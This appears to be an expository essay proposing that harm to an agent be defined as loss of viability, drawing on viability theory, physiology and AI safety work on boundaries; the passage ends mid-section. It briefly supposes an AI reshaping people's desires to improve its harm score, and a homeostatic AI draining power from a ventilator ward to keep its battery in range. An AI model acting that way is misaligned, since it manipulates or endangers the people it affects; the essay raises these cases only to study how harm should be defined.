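# Defining harm to an agent as loss of viability

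## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Under the viability definition, an event harms an agent when it pushes the agent out of its viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can still keep itself going. This definition does not depend on what the agent wants. Research on artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, usually defines harm as preference frustration, which roughly means that the world is not as the agent wants it to be. In the viability definition, "agent" includes bacteria and people, and perhaps some machines and institutions.

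The viability kernel comes from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. The limits used to define it come mostly from physiology. An example with a bottle of water can introduce both.

### The hiker and the thief

A hiker is crossing dry country. Her state is everything about her and her surroundings that affects what can happen next, including how much water is in her body, how much is in her bottle, and how far away the nearest spring is. The state space is the set of all states she could be in, and the constraint set, K, contains those in which she is alive. She can walk, rest, drink or turn back. These are her controls, the available actions that affect how her state changes. Her body also sweats to keep her temperature down, and her kidneys retain water. This regulation is called homeostasis, and it keeps the quantities her survival depends on within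 their limits despite disturbance.

Suppose she can walk for six hours without drinking before she collapses and dies, and the litre in her bottle would give her two more. She is seven hours from the only spring, with no phone, when a thief empties the bottle. She is not yet thirsty, and every quantity in her body is well within its limits, so she is still in K. But nothing she can do will get her to the spring alive. She has left the viability kernel, which is the set of states in K from which at least one course of action keeps her in K for the whole period considered. If the thief had emptied the bottle when she was three hours from the spring, she would have lost the same litre but stayed in the kernel.

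Engineers distinguish between a system that has not failed yet and one that can still avoid failing. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), starts from a set of failure states and calls other states unviable if they inevitably lead into that set. Applied to harm, this means an agent is harmed when it loses its last way to avoid failure, which may be hours or years before anyone can see an injury.

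Because every mortal creature eventually dies, its kernel is empty if the period considered is unlimited, and nothing could push it out of an empty kernel. For people, someone therefore has to choose a finite period.

### Why leave preferences out?

Anyone who wants to keep an AI system from harming people needs some account of what harm is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which presents a framework for building AI systems whose safety people can verify, notes that many proposed safety specifications depend on recognising when harm occurs. The draft of the European Union's AI Act also used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). The same paper cites the judgement that philosophers' attempts to explain harm are "a mess".

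*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* starts from a definition of harm that compares utilities, numbers that express how good an outcome is. An event causes harm if the utility of its outcome is below a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. To apply this definition, someone has to supply the utilities, and for people these usually come from their preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists familiar problems with basing alignment on people's preferences: they are hard to infer from behavior, they change, some are anti-social, and there is no uncontroversial way to combine those of many people. People also disagree about what is harmful. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion all count as harmful to human life and, if so, whether an AI should refuse to tell anyone how to obtain them.

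The problem most directly relevant to AI is that a persuasive system can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that gets compliance by shaping people's desires. An AI scored on how little frustration it causes could improve its score by teaching people to want less.

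Viability is appealing mainly because its limits don't depend on what someone has been persuaded to want. Limits on body temperature or blood oxygen apply equally to infants, people in a coma and animals, who can't say what they want. Heylighen gives a deeper reason for starting with viability. On this account, good and bad originate in self-maintenance, the activity by which a living system produces the conditions of its own continued existence. What helps that activity is positive, and what threatens it is negative. Likes and dislikes evolved as stand-ins for these effects. An animal that dislikes bitterness, for example, can spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. If that is right, viability is the original standard and preference is a proxy for it, although people plainly care about many things that have no bearing on staying alive.

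In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that no system can have a complete specification of harm if harm is defined by something external to its specifications. A viability definition does not seem to avoid this problem, because a person's limits are facts about that person, and an AI would have to learn them just as it would have to learn her preferences. It is still reasonable to hope that bodily limits are easier than preferences to get roughly right, and harder for the AI to change.

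### From Bernard to artificial life

The starting point was the *milieu intérieur*, the French physiologist Claude Bernard's nineteenth-century term for the internal environment in which the body's cells live. The American physiologist Walter Cannon later named the processes that hold this environment steady "homeostasis". Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), then described this idea geometrically. He treated the essential variables, quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits for the organism to survive, as the axes of a space. The organism can live only inside a bounded region of that space. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) traces the whole tradition of viability research back to this picture.

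Ashby's region is the constraint set, K. The kernel comes from viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop later, in 1976, inspired by the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Aubin represented chance by a rule that assigns to each state a set of possible directions of change instead of a single one, and necessity by the requirement that the state never leave a given set. The basic problem is to find the kernel, which is the set of starting states from which at least one possible history meets that requirement. The mathematics is not specific to living things, and researchers have also applied it to economies and ecosystems.

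Researchers in artificial life, who study living processes by building models of them, used viability to try to explain how anything can be good or bad *for* an organism. A coffee machine is broken only relative to what its designer or owner wants from it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) argue in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that the standard for an organism comes instead from what it needs to go on existing.

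Their model needs only two kinds of chemical, a food and a catalyst that makes more of itself from the food and also decays. With the food concentration held at 1.4, the catalyst in a cell rises to a stable concentration of 7.57 if it starts above about 1.76, and falls to zero if it starts below that. If the food concentration stays below about 1.09, the cell cannot survive however much catalyst it starts with. These boundaries follow from the reaction rates, not from rules about survival written into the model.

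The model also distinguishes precarious states from terminal ones. In a precarious state, the cell will die if conditions stay as they are but can recover if they change, for instance if more food arrives in time. In a terminal state, the cell is still alive but no change in conditions can save it, because food cannot get through its membrane fast enough. The robbed hiker is in a terminal state. A precarious state is inside the kernel only if the agent can act to bring about the change it needs.

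McShaffrey and Beer make a related distinction between dying, which takes time and happens while the organism is still within its limits, and death, the moment it crosses them. They take the organism's behaviour as given by the model's equations and ask whether it will survive, whereas Aubin asks whether any available course of action would let it survive. A hiker with a full bottle who is about to walk the wrong way is inside Aubin's kernel, but McShaffrey and Beer's method would already class her as dying. The viability definition of harm follows Aubin, so it depends on what an agent could do to survive, whether or not the agent will do it.

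None of this work establishes that anyone should avoid causing harm. Barandiaran and Egbert explain how food can be good for a cell, but they do not conclude that starving the cell wrongs it. Anyone who uses viability to decide what an AI must not do is adding the claim that causing such harm is wrong, and has to defend that claim separately.

### Where the definition comes from

The definition has no founding text. The closest is a series of essays from the Axio Project, an online project on ethics and AI. *Risk Is Harm* (2025) defines harm as "Reduction of another agent's viable futures" and applies this to probabilities, so someone who raises a stranger's chance of death from 2% to 8% has already harmed the stranger, whether or not the stranger dies. The wording is close to the viability definition, but the essay has no constraint set, essential variables or kernel, and it uses "viable"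 in the everyday sense. A broken arm therefore counts as a loss of viable futures, without any test of whether the victim can still keep going.

A later piece, *The Axionic Injunction* (McFadzean, 2025), which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, comes closer in form to the viability definition. It holds that an action harms an agent if it forces the agent out of a certain region of states and no admissible path leads back. As in the viability definition, suffering and violated preferences play no part. However, the region consists of states of interpretation (roughly, the conditions under which an agent's goals keep their meaning) and has nothing to do with food or temperature. Another essay in the series, *Axionic Alignment — Interlude II* (2025), uses "kernel" to mean the machinery in an AI that determines what counts as success, which is unrelated to Aubin's term. It also states outright that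 the project does not enforce human safety.

Within AI safety itself, the most similar work is on boundaries. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a forum post, suggests that an agent is safe as long as its membrane is intact. The membrane can be a bacterium's literal membrane, a national border or a person's control over what enters her mind. The post presents this as a way to respect agents without talking about their preferences. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, says the aim is to formalise injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, among other things.

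The two ideas lead to different conclusions about the hiker's bottle. When a reader of the membranes post asked about destroying all of someone's food sources without touching her body, davidad replied that this almost surely breaches no boundary, so an AI would need extra goals such as providing clean water and sustenance. Under the viability definition, destroying the food counts as harm without any extra goal if it leaves the person with no way to survive.

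*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses Aubin's kernel to help define what an agent is, but does not define what it would mean to harm one. The paper simulates a small system that suffers random damage and can use a budget to repair itself. It then computes the kernel, which is the set of states from which the system can stay in repair without running out of budget. If there are no such states, the paper counts no agent as present.

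The proposal combines Aubin's viability kernel with physiological limits and the idea from artificial life that things can be good or bad for a system by its own standard. Like the boundaries work, it aims to avoid relying on preferences. None of these authors defends the whole proposal.

### An AI's own homeostasis is a different matter

A separate line of work in AI safety also borrows from homeostasis and is easily confused with this proposal. Its proponents want to give an AI bounded goals of its own. The system tries to keep several quantities near their targets rather than maximise one, and it loses score for overshooting as well as for falling short. An AI with a target of 100 paperclips, for example, stops at about 100. They hope that a system with bounded goals will have less reason to go to extremes.

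The case for homeostatic goals is a claim about how an AI should be motivated. The viability definition concerns those the AI affects, and either can hold without the other. An AI with homeostatic goals might keep its own battery between 40% and 60% by draining the power supply to a ward full of ventilators. An AI with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, might still follow a strict rule never to push a person out of her viability kernel. The two ideas may well work better together, but evidence that homeostatic goals moderate an AI's behavior does not support defining harm as loss of viability.

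### Cases for a definition of harm

A definition of harm should give sensible results in at least the following eight cases, several of which come from the online discussions of boundaries.

- Death. One person kills another, who was healthy. A harder version is euthanasia, where the person who dies asked for it.
- A healed injury. A careless driver breaks a cyclist's arm. It hurts for weeks, then mends completely.
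- Chronic illness. Dust at work leaves someone with a lung disease that medicine keeps in check for the next forty years.
- Useful surgery. A surgeon cuts into a consenting patient to remove a tumour. Davidad's worry is an overzealous protector that stops the blade at the skin.
- A painless betrayal. A man's closest friend works against him for decades and he never finds out. One reader proposed a crueller variant, in which Bob creates and torments minds that Steve would care about, and Steve never learns of it.
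- A manipulated desire. A system persuades someone to want what it has to offer and then supplies it, leaving a satisfied customer. Davidad concedes that advertising is a weak point for boundaries.
- A harm that would have happened anyway. An assassin shoots a man who has already swallowed a fatal dose of poison. Similarly, someone might pour more concrete around a house whose occupant is already walled in.
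- A failure to help. Someone is dying, and a bystander has the cure and keeps it. Davidad holds that leaving out a beneficial act breaches no boundary, and *The Ethics of Viability* (2025), another of the Axio essays, likewise denies that withholding aid is harm. A reader asked davidad whether that still holds when the disease is about to destroy the very boundary that the cure would protect.

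## How a viability kernel is defined and computed

For the hiker, finding the edge of the kernel took only arithmetic: hours she could walk against hours to the spring. In less tidy cases someone has to write down how the state changes and what the agent can do about it. Viability theory uses a controlled system:

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) in U(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state at time t, x′(t) is its rate of change, u(t) is the control the agent is using, and U(x) is the set of controls available to it in state x. The function f represents everything the agent does not choose, such as how fast a walking body loses water in the heat. U depends on the state because, for example, the hiker cannot drink from an empty bottle.

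The viability kernel of K, written Viab(K), is the set of starting states in K from which at least one choice of controls over time keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0. The agent doesn't have to know about these controls. For example, a hiker who could reach a spring she has never heard of is in the kernel, unless the modeller accounts for her ignorance when defining U.

The viability kernel for a finite period T is the set of states from which the system can stay in K from time 0 to time T. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, writes this set as Viab(K, T). He proves that, for systems governed by a differential equation, it consists of the states whose longest possible stay in K is at least T. That longest stay is the survival time T*, which is also one way to measure amounts of harm. Lengthening the period shrinks the kernel or leaves it unchanged, so a woman of eighty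 can be inside the ten-year kernel but outside the fifty-year one.

### The condition at the edge

Nobody can check every course of action over unlimited time. A theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 replaces that search with a check at each state. It covers systems without controls, x′ = f(x), where f is continuous and K is closed, meaning K includes its edge. From every state in K, some path stays in K, at least for a while, if and only if the velocity f(x) at each state points into K or along its edge.

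"Along its edge" is defined exactly, even where the edge has corners. Suppose a step of length h from x in the direction v ends at some distance from K. The direction is allowed if, for some sequence of steps with h shrinking to zero, that distance divided by h also shrinks to zero. The allowed directions at x form the tangent cone, T_K(x). Every direction is allowed in the interior of K, so the condition restricts movement only at the edge. According to Aubin, mathematicians forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

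With controls, the condition is that at every state x in K, at least one available control u gives a velocity f(x, u) in the tangent cone. Aubin (2011) states the theorem for this case in *Viability and Capturability*. One of its technical assumptions is that the velocities available at each state form a convex set, so any blend of two of them is also available. If K meets the condition everywhere, it is its own kernel. Usually K fails somewhere, and the kernel is the largest closed subset of K that meets the condition at its own edge.

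Suppose a car is d metres from a cliff edge and moving towards it at v metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. K is the set of states in which d is at least zero. If the car is still moving forward when it reaches the edge, it leaves K whatever the driver does, so K is not viable.

The kernel contains the states in which the car has room to stop, which means d is at least v²/10. To see that this set passes, suppose the driver brakes at a rate b. The car's margin, d − v²/10, then changes at the rate v(b/5 − 1). Under full braking, b = 5, this rate is zero, so a car that starts on the edge of the kernel stays on the edge until it stops at the brink. With any gentler braking the rate is negative, and the car leaves the kernel. At 20 metres per second the stopping distance is 40 metres, so a car moving at that speed 30 metres from the cliff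 is outside the kernel, even though it is undamaged and still on the road. Even under full braking, it goes off the cliff two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

The regulation map assigns to each state in the kernel the set of safe controls, meaning those that keep the state in the kernel. The driver may do anything for the moment when well away from the edge, but on the edge the only safe control is full braking. In discrete time, an agent that picks any control from the map at each step never leaves the kernel. Aubin warns that this guarantee can fail in continuous time.

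### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

Few viability kernels have a formula as simple as v²/10. For the rest, the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre devised an algorithm that works on systems that move in discrete steps. It runs as follows on a finite list of states.

1. Start with K₀ = K, the list of all states in which the agent is alive.
2. For each state on the list, find every state the agent could be in one step later. If none of these successors is on the list, delete the state.
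3. Repeat step 2 with the shortened list, and stop when a pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, if F(x) is the set of successors of x, then Kₙ₊₁ = {x in Kₙ : F(x) ∩ Kₙ ≠ ∅}.

The first pass deletes the states from which the agent dies at the next step whatever it does. The second deletes those from which every move leads to death or to a state deleted in the first pass, so the agent dies within two steps. After n passes, the list holds exactly the states from which the agent can survive n more steps. To compute a finite-period kernel for n steps, one can therefore stop after n passes.

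When a pass deletes nothing, every state on the list has a successor on the list, so a path starting from any of them can stay on the list forever. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) note in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* that a finite list always reaches this point, because each earlier pass removes at least one state.

Saint-Pierre's algorithm computes the kernel without following any single life from start to finish. Simulation would require trying many courses of action from each starting state. Aubin objects that the number of courses becomes huge, and that no finite simulation can establish that an agent survives forever. However, Saint-Pierre's method needs much more memory as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables give ten thousand states and five give ten billion. Aubin puts the practical limit at about four or five variables. Larger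 problems need other methods, including learned approximations.

### A forager and its food

In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, a forager lives on a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with food on cell 0. Its energy is a whole number from 1 to 4. At each step it moves one cell or stays where it is. If the step ends on cell 0, its energy becomes 4. Otherwise it loses 1 unit of energy, and it dies when its energy reaches 0. K contains all 20 combinations of cell and energy in which the forager is alive.

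The first pass deletes states with no surviving successor. A forager with energy 1 dies at the next step unless that step ends on the food. It cannot reach the food in one step from cells 2, 3 or 4, so the pass deletes these 3 states.

In the second pass, a forager on cell 3 with energy 2 can only reach cells 2, 3 and 4 with energy 1, and the first pass deleted all three of those states. A forager on cell 4 with energy 2 can also reach only deleted states, so the second pass deletes both starting states. A forager on cell 2 with energy 2 survives because it can step to cell 1 with energy 1 and then onto the food.

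The third pass deletes one state, cell 4 with energy 3, whose successors are cells 3 and 4 with energy 2. The fourth pass deletes nothing. This table shows which pass removed each state.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 4 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Energy 3 | kept | kept | kept | kept | pass 3 |
| Energy 2 | kept | kept | kept | pass 2 | pass 2 |
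| Energy 1 | kept | kept | pass 1 | pass 1 | pass 1 |

The kernel is the 14 remaining states, those in which the forager's energy is at least its distance from the food.

The forager could never reach some of these states by itself from cell 0. If it leaves the food with energy 4, it arrives on cell 2 with energy 2 and has to turn back. It can be on cell 3 with energy 4 only if it started there or something put it there. How an agent reached its present state doesn't affect the kernel, which depends on where the agent can go from there.

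### Two thefts

Suppose the forager is on cell 3 with energy 4. It can safely step towards the food, or rest for one step and then go. Stepping away to cell 4 would be fatal, since it would arrive there with energy 3.

A thief takes 1 unit. The forager now has energy 3 at distance 3, which is still in the kernel but leaves it no margin. Its regulation map now contains one move instead of two, so it must walk straight to the food. A single step of rest would leave it unable to reach the food. Under the viability definition as it stands, this theft is not a harm. Whether lost margin should count is a question about measuring amounts of harm.

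Suppose the thief takes 2 units instead. The forager is then on cell 3 with energy 2, a state that the second pass deleted. Even if it heads straight for the food, it reaches cell 2 with energy 1 and then cell 1 with energy 0, where it dies one cell short. The harm happens at the theft, two steps before the death. The forager is outside the kernel because its energy is too low for its distance from the food; with the same energy on cell 2, it could still reach the food.

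### Sets that resemble the kernel

If we used K itself to define harm, we would date the forager's harm to the moment of death. K has 20 states and the kernel has 14; the other 6 are terminal states. Aubin notes that the mathematician Henri Poincaré used the term "shadow" of K for the points of K from which every path leaves K in finite time.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system settles towards a particular state or cycle. It depends on what the agent actually does. If the settled state is resting on the food with energy 4, the basin for a forager that never moves is the 4 states on cell 0. For a forager that always walks to the food and stays there, the basin is all 14 states of the kernel. The kernel is the same for both foragers because they have the same options. A viable forager also doesn't have to settle anywhere, since it could pace between cell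 0 and cell 2 forever. Finally, the usual definition of a basin allows a path to leave K and come back, but an organism that leaves K dies.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, compute one kernel for the system under its default behaviour, which they call the shelter, and another for the system with every available control, which they call the manageable region. They illustrate these with ducklings on a river. In the nest, the ducklings are safe without swimming. On the water around it, they drift towards danger unless they swim against the current, and once they go over a waterfall they cannot get back up.

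If the forager's default is to stay put, its shelter is the 4 states on cell 0, and surviving from the other 10 states in the kernel requires effort. The viability definition of harm does not distinguish between these two groups, so an injury that moves someone from the shelter to a state where she can survive only with constant treatment does not count as harm, as long as the treatment is available to her.

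The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some course of action reaches the target in finite time without leaving K on the way. If the forager's target is to be on the food with energy 4, the capture basin is again the same 14 states. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* (Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, 2016) proves for continuous-time systems in general that if a target lies inside the kernel, so does its capture basin. The agent can go to the target and then do whatever keeps it alive from there. The result often makes it easier to show that someone is in the kernel. If the hiker can reach a spring and live there for the period considered, there is no need to examine her other options. Being able to reach a shady rock with no water doesn't show that she is in the kernel, because the rock is not in it.

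The invariance kernel is stricter, containing only the states from which every course of action stays in K. The forager's is empty because it could wander off and starve from any cell. A person's is empty too, because anyone could stop drinking water. Harm therefore cannot mean being pushed out of the invariance kernel, since nobody is in it.

Invariance is the right requirement when u stands for something the agent doesn't choose, such as the weather. Most real situations involve both choices and outside forces, and for these the relevant set is the guaranteed kernel, the states from which the agent can survive whatever another party does. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses a version called the "discriminating kernel", in which the agent sees the other party's current move before choosing its own. This makes survival easier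 than if the agent had to commit first. The forager example has had no rivals or fences so far, but they become important in attributing harm to an act.

### How a grid calculation goes wrong

The forager's world is described in whole numbers, so its computed kernel is exact. Body temperature and blood sugar vary continuously, so using Saint-Pierre's algorithm on them requires replacing their range with a grid of sample points. A step from one grid point rarely ends exactly on another.

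Suppose the forager burns 1.4 units of energy per step, but the list of states still has only whole-number energy levels. A step from energy 4 that ends away from the food leaves 2.6, which is not on the list. If applied literally, the algorithm would find no successor for any state more than one cell from the food, and would delete all those states. The standard remedy is to enlarge the set of successors to include any listed state close enough to where the step actually ends. If "close enough" means within half a unit, 2.6 counts as 3.

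This gives the forager an extra 0.4 units of energy at every such step. The algorithm returns the same 14 states as before, but one of them is not viable. A forager that starts on cell 4 with energy 4 actually drops to 2.6, then 1.2, and then dies on cell 1. The other 13 states are in the true kernel. Rounding down instead, so that 2.6 counts as 2, leaves 10 states. All 10 are viable, but 3 other viable states are missing.

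The usual enlargement therefore gives what Liniger and Lygeros call an outer approximation, which contains the true kernel along with some states from which the agent cannot survive. They were steering miniature race cars around a track and wanted any errors to be on the safe side. They assume the rounding error always pushes the car the wrong way, and keep only the states from which the car can still stay on the track. This gives an inner approximation, which lies entirely within the true kernel. In simulations and on a real track, it made the cars drive more safely but slightly increased their lap times.

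The computation tends to be optimistic, but this is not guaranteed. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre point out that the enlargement must be large enough to make up for the rounding, or the algorithm deletes viable states, but small enough not to give the agent abilities it lacks. They prove that with the right balance the computed set converges to the true kernel as the grid becomes finer. But every actual calculation uses a particular grid, and Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, warn that at a fixed resolution the computed kernel may be neither an outer nor an inner approximation, and may class unsafe states as safe.

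Replacing continuous time with discrete steps carelessly can distort the kernel even more. Aubin gives the example of a standard equation for population growth, x′ = rx(1 − x). A population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there forever for any r ≥ 0, so the whole interval is viable. In the similar-looking discrete formula, the next value of x is rx(1 − x). Once r exceeds 4, nearly every starting value eventually leaves the interval, and the kernel shrinks to a Cantor set, a set of scattered points that contains no interval. Deriving the discrete step from the original equation avoids this error.

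Some methods compute guaranteed inner and outer bounds on the kernel. Monnet and colleagues do this for a car on hilly ground between two cliffs, whose engine and brakes are too weak to save it from some positions and speeds. They first find small regions that are certainly viable, around the tops and bottoms of the hills where the car can stand still, which took 10 seconds of computing. They then divide the remaining states into boxes. If some control takes every state in a box safely into the viable region, the box joins that region. If every control takes the whole box out of K or into states already ruled out, the method rules out the box too. It splits any other box and tries again, down to a set precision. After 1 hour and 23 minutes, it had sorted the boxes into certainly viable, certainly not viable, and undecided. Tabbara and colleagues also split undecided cells, and tested their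 method on systems with up to five variables.

Both bounds matter for a definition of harm, because harm here is a crossing from inside the kernel to outside, and a mistake about either the starting state or the ending state can hide it. An AI meant to avoid harming people therefore can't rely on an inner approximation alone, as the race cars do. Suppose someone carries the forager that burns 1.4 units per step from cell 3 to cell 4 while it has energy 4. The forager leaves the true kernel, but the optimistic set of 14 states still includes its new state, so no harm registers. If a thief takes 2 units from it on cell 3, it also leaves the kernel, but the pessimistic set of 10 states misses the harm because it already excluded the forager's state before the theft.

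A safer rule would use both sets, flagging any act that takes an agent from a state not proved hopeless to a state not proved viable. This would catch both of the forager's cases and, if the bounds are sound, every true exit from the kernel. It would also produce false alarms, because it would flag acts that make no difference to an agent whose state is undecided both before and after.

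## Homeostasis and the limits of survival

In the forager example, we assumed that death occurs at zero energy. For a living body, K has to come from physiology, by finding out which quantities matter and how far each can move before the body stops working. Core temperature, the temperature deep inside the head and trunk, is a good first case because doctors know its limits fairly well.

### Core temperature

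A healthy adult's core temperature stays close to 37°C. Nerve endings in the skin and deeper in the body respond to heat and cold, and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, combines their signals. When the body is too warm, blood vessels in the skin widen and the person sweats. When it is too cold, those vessels narrow and the muscles shiver. The person may also change their behavior, such as by taking off a coat when hot or looking for shelter when cold. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed (2026), in *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, class temperature regulation among the corrections that work over minutes to hours. The body can tolerate this delay because its core temperature can drift several degrees before cells suffer damage.

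Doctors diagnose hypothermia when body temperature falls below 35°C. The person shivers hard at first, but the shivering stops somewhere around 30 to 32°C, and by then she may be too weak and confused to find shelter. Below about 28°C her heart can fall into a fatal rhythm. Suppose her body temperature is 30°C and she is alone in the snow with no rescue on the way. She is still in K because she is alive, but everything that could have warmed her has failed, so she is outside the kernel. The kernel's lower temperature limit is several degrees above that of K.

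At the upper end, heat stroke begins at about 40°C, and *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives 45°C as the point past which an organism can never return. Neither the upper nor the lower limit is exact. In 1980 a man in Atlanta recovered from heat stroke after his temperature reached 46.5°C. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish doctor trapped under ice in Norway, recovered after her temperature fell to 13.7°C and her heart stopped, because a hospital team rewarmed her blood outside her body. Anyone who defines K for people has to decide whether K includes a person whose heart has stopped but whom doctors could still revive.

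### Cannon and Ashby

In Cannon's definition of homeostasis, which Barandiaran and Egbert quote, coordinated processes keep the body steady. He chose the Greek *homeo-*, "similar", over *homo-*, "same", because a steady state can vary within limits. In *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) he discussed the body's water, salt, sugar, oxygen and heat in turn, and gave a chapter to margins of safety, such as the second kidney that most people could live without. He was explaining how the body keeps a variable in its normal range, but K depends on how far that range lies from death.

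Ashby's essential variables come closer to K. They are closely tied to survival and to one another, so a large change in one soon brings large changes in the rest. Blood pressure is an essential variable, unlike hair length.

Sweating and shivering are inborn responses, but in *Design for a Brain* (1952) Ashby asked how an animal with no inborn response to a situation could come to behave in a way that keeps it alive. His answer was ultrastability, which needs two feedback loops. The first is the animal's ordinary behaviour, a rule for responding to its surroundings. The second acts only when an essential variable passes one of its limits, and it then changes the rule at random until some rule brings the variable back. For example, a kitten that burns itself at a fire tries different behaviours until it settles at a distance where it is warm and unhurt.

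In the late 1940s, Ashby built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet whose movements sent current to the other units. If a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 settings, whose values Ashby had chosen at random. The four units together had 390,625 (25⁴) combinations of settings, and the machine stepped through them until it reached one where all four magnets stayed near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine stepped through combinations again and usually settled into a new arrangement.

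An animal has to reach the limit that starts the search before it reaches the limit that kills it. The kitten has to feel pain well before the burn is fatal, and it has to survive the search. Ultrastability also affects which controls belong in U. Someone who can learn a new way to get food has a larger kernel than someone with the same body who can't. A drug that destroyed the ability to learn could therefore leave a person outside her kernel without changing her temperature or blood pressure.

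### Set points that move

A thermostat has a fixed target, or set point. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed the term "allostasis", meaning stability through change, for regulation in which the target moves. According to *Thyroid Allostasis*, allostasis keeps the principles of homeostasis but adapts set points and other boundaries of control.

Fever is the standard example. During an infection, immune cells release substances that lead the hypothalamus to raise the body's target temperature, say from 37°C to 39°C. A patient at 37°C then feels cold, shivers and pulls up the blankets, and the shivering stops once she reaches 39°C. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed stress that her temperature regulation is working normally, but towards a different target.

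Regulation can also act before anything has gone wrong. For instance, blood pressure rises before a person wakes. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature fell significantly, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

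The limits of K have to be limits of survival, so they do not move when the set point does. The feverish patient's set point has risen by two degrees, but the temperature that would kill her has not, so she has two degrees less to spare. An AI that measured harm by distance from 37°C would raise an alarm about a fever that may be helping her, and one that measured it by distance from the current set point would detect no harm as the set point climbed.

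### Wear from regulation

Allostatic load affects K. It is the cumulative wear that regulation itself causes, and allostatic overload is the point at which this wear produces illness. Mohiyeddini and Kamel-ElSayed describe one way this happens. Under lasting stress, the hormone cortisol stays high, and the brain's receptors for it become fewer or less responsive. Those receptors normally help switch off cortisol production, so cortisol stays high for longer, and the body begins to regulate it around the raised level as if that level were normal.

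In *A mathematical representation of the reactive scope model*, Wright, Buch and colleagues (2023) model this general kind of wear with equations. They follow the level y of one substance involved in the stress response. Below a threshold P, y is within the animal's normal daily and seasonal range. Between P and a higher threshold R, the animal can cope for a while, and above R it becomes ill. R falls at a constant rate whenever y is above P and recovers when y drops below P, but only up to a ceiling M. Whenever y is above R, M falls too and never recovers.

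In an invented example, P is 0.5, R and M both start at 1, and every rate is 0.1 per day. A stress holds y at 0.8. If it lasts one day, R drops to 0.9 and then returns to 1. If it lasts four days, R reaches 0.8 after two days and the animal spends the other two in overload. By the end, R is 0.6 and M is 0.8. After two days of rest, R is back at 0.8, which is as high as it can now go. If the same stress then returns, overload begins at once.

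The range an animal can tolerate depends on its past, which seems to conflict with the rule that only the present state determines membership in the kernel. Including wear in the state resolves this. In the larger space of points (y, R, M), the set where y is at most R is fixed. However, it is a set of healthy states rather than living ones, because crossing R causes illness, not immediate death.

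Wright and colleagues reproduced hormone levels from an experiment on house sparrows, but they chose several of the model's values by inspection and acknowledge that the match does not validate the model. To test it, they propose putting an animal through at least three stresses, each severe enough to cause overload, and estimating the rate of wear from each successive pair. If the estimates agree, the tolerated range is shrinking linearly, as the model predicts.

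### Disturbed variables and lost viability

Homeostasis is disrupted, as the term is used here, when a regulated variable is outside its usual resting range. An agent may still be viable during such a disruption, or may not be viable even though all its variables look normal.

| | Inside the kernel | Outside the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in their usual range | A healthy person at rest | A person with an early tumour that no treatment can stop |
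| Variables disturbed | A runner in mid-race, or a patient with a mild fever | A patient in the last hours of septic shock |

The runner's heart rate may be triple its resting value and her core temperature 39°C, but she can stop, drink and cool down. The strain may even do her good. *Periodization Theory*, a paper on athletic training, describes how well-judged stress can build resilience to similar stress later, while persistent or excessive stress adds to allostatic load. *The Oxygen Paradox, the French Paradox, and age-related diseases* describes mild stresses that temporarily switch on protective genes in cells. A coach who trains a runner hard may therefore be enlarging her kernel.

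The person with the tumour is in the opposite position. Suppose the period is ten years, and the tumour will kill her in about three whatever anyone does. On the day it becomes untreatable, her temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar may all be normal. Those variables determine whether she is in K today, but whether she is in the kernel depends on the tumour. The state therefore has to include the tumour, even though it is not an essential variable. An AI that monitored only vital signs would miss the loss. The choice of period also matters, since she is still inside the two-year kernel.

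In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure so low that the organs fail. Earlier in the illness, the same kinds of variables are disturbed, but the patient is still viable because antibiotics and fluids can save them.

### Adverse and adaptive effects

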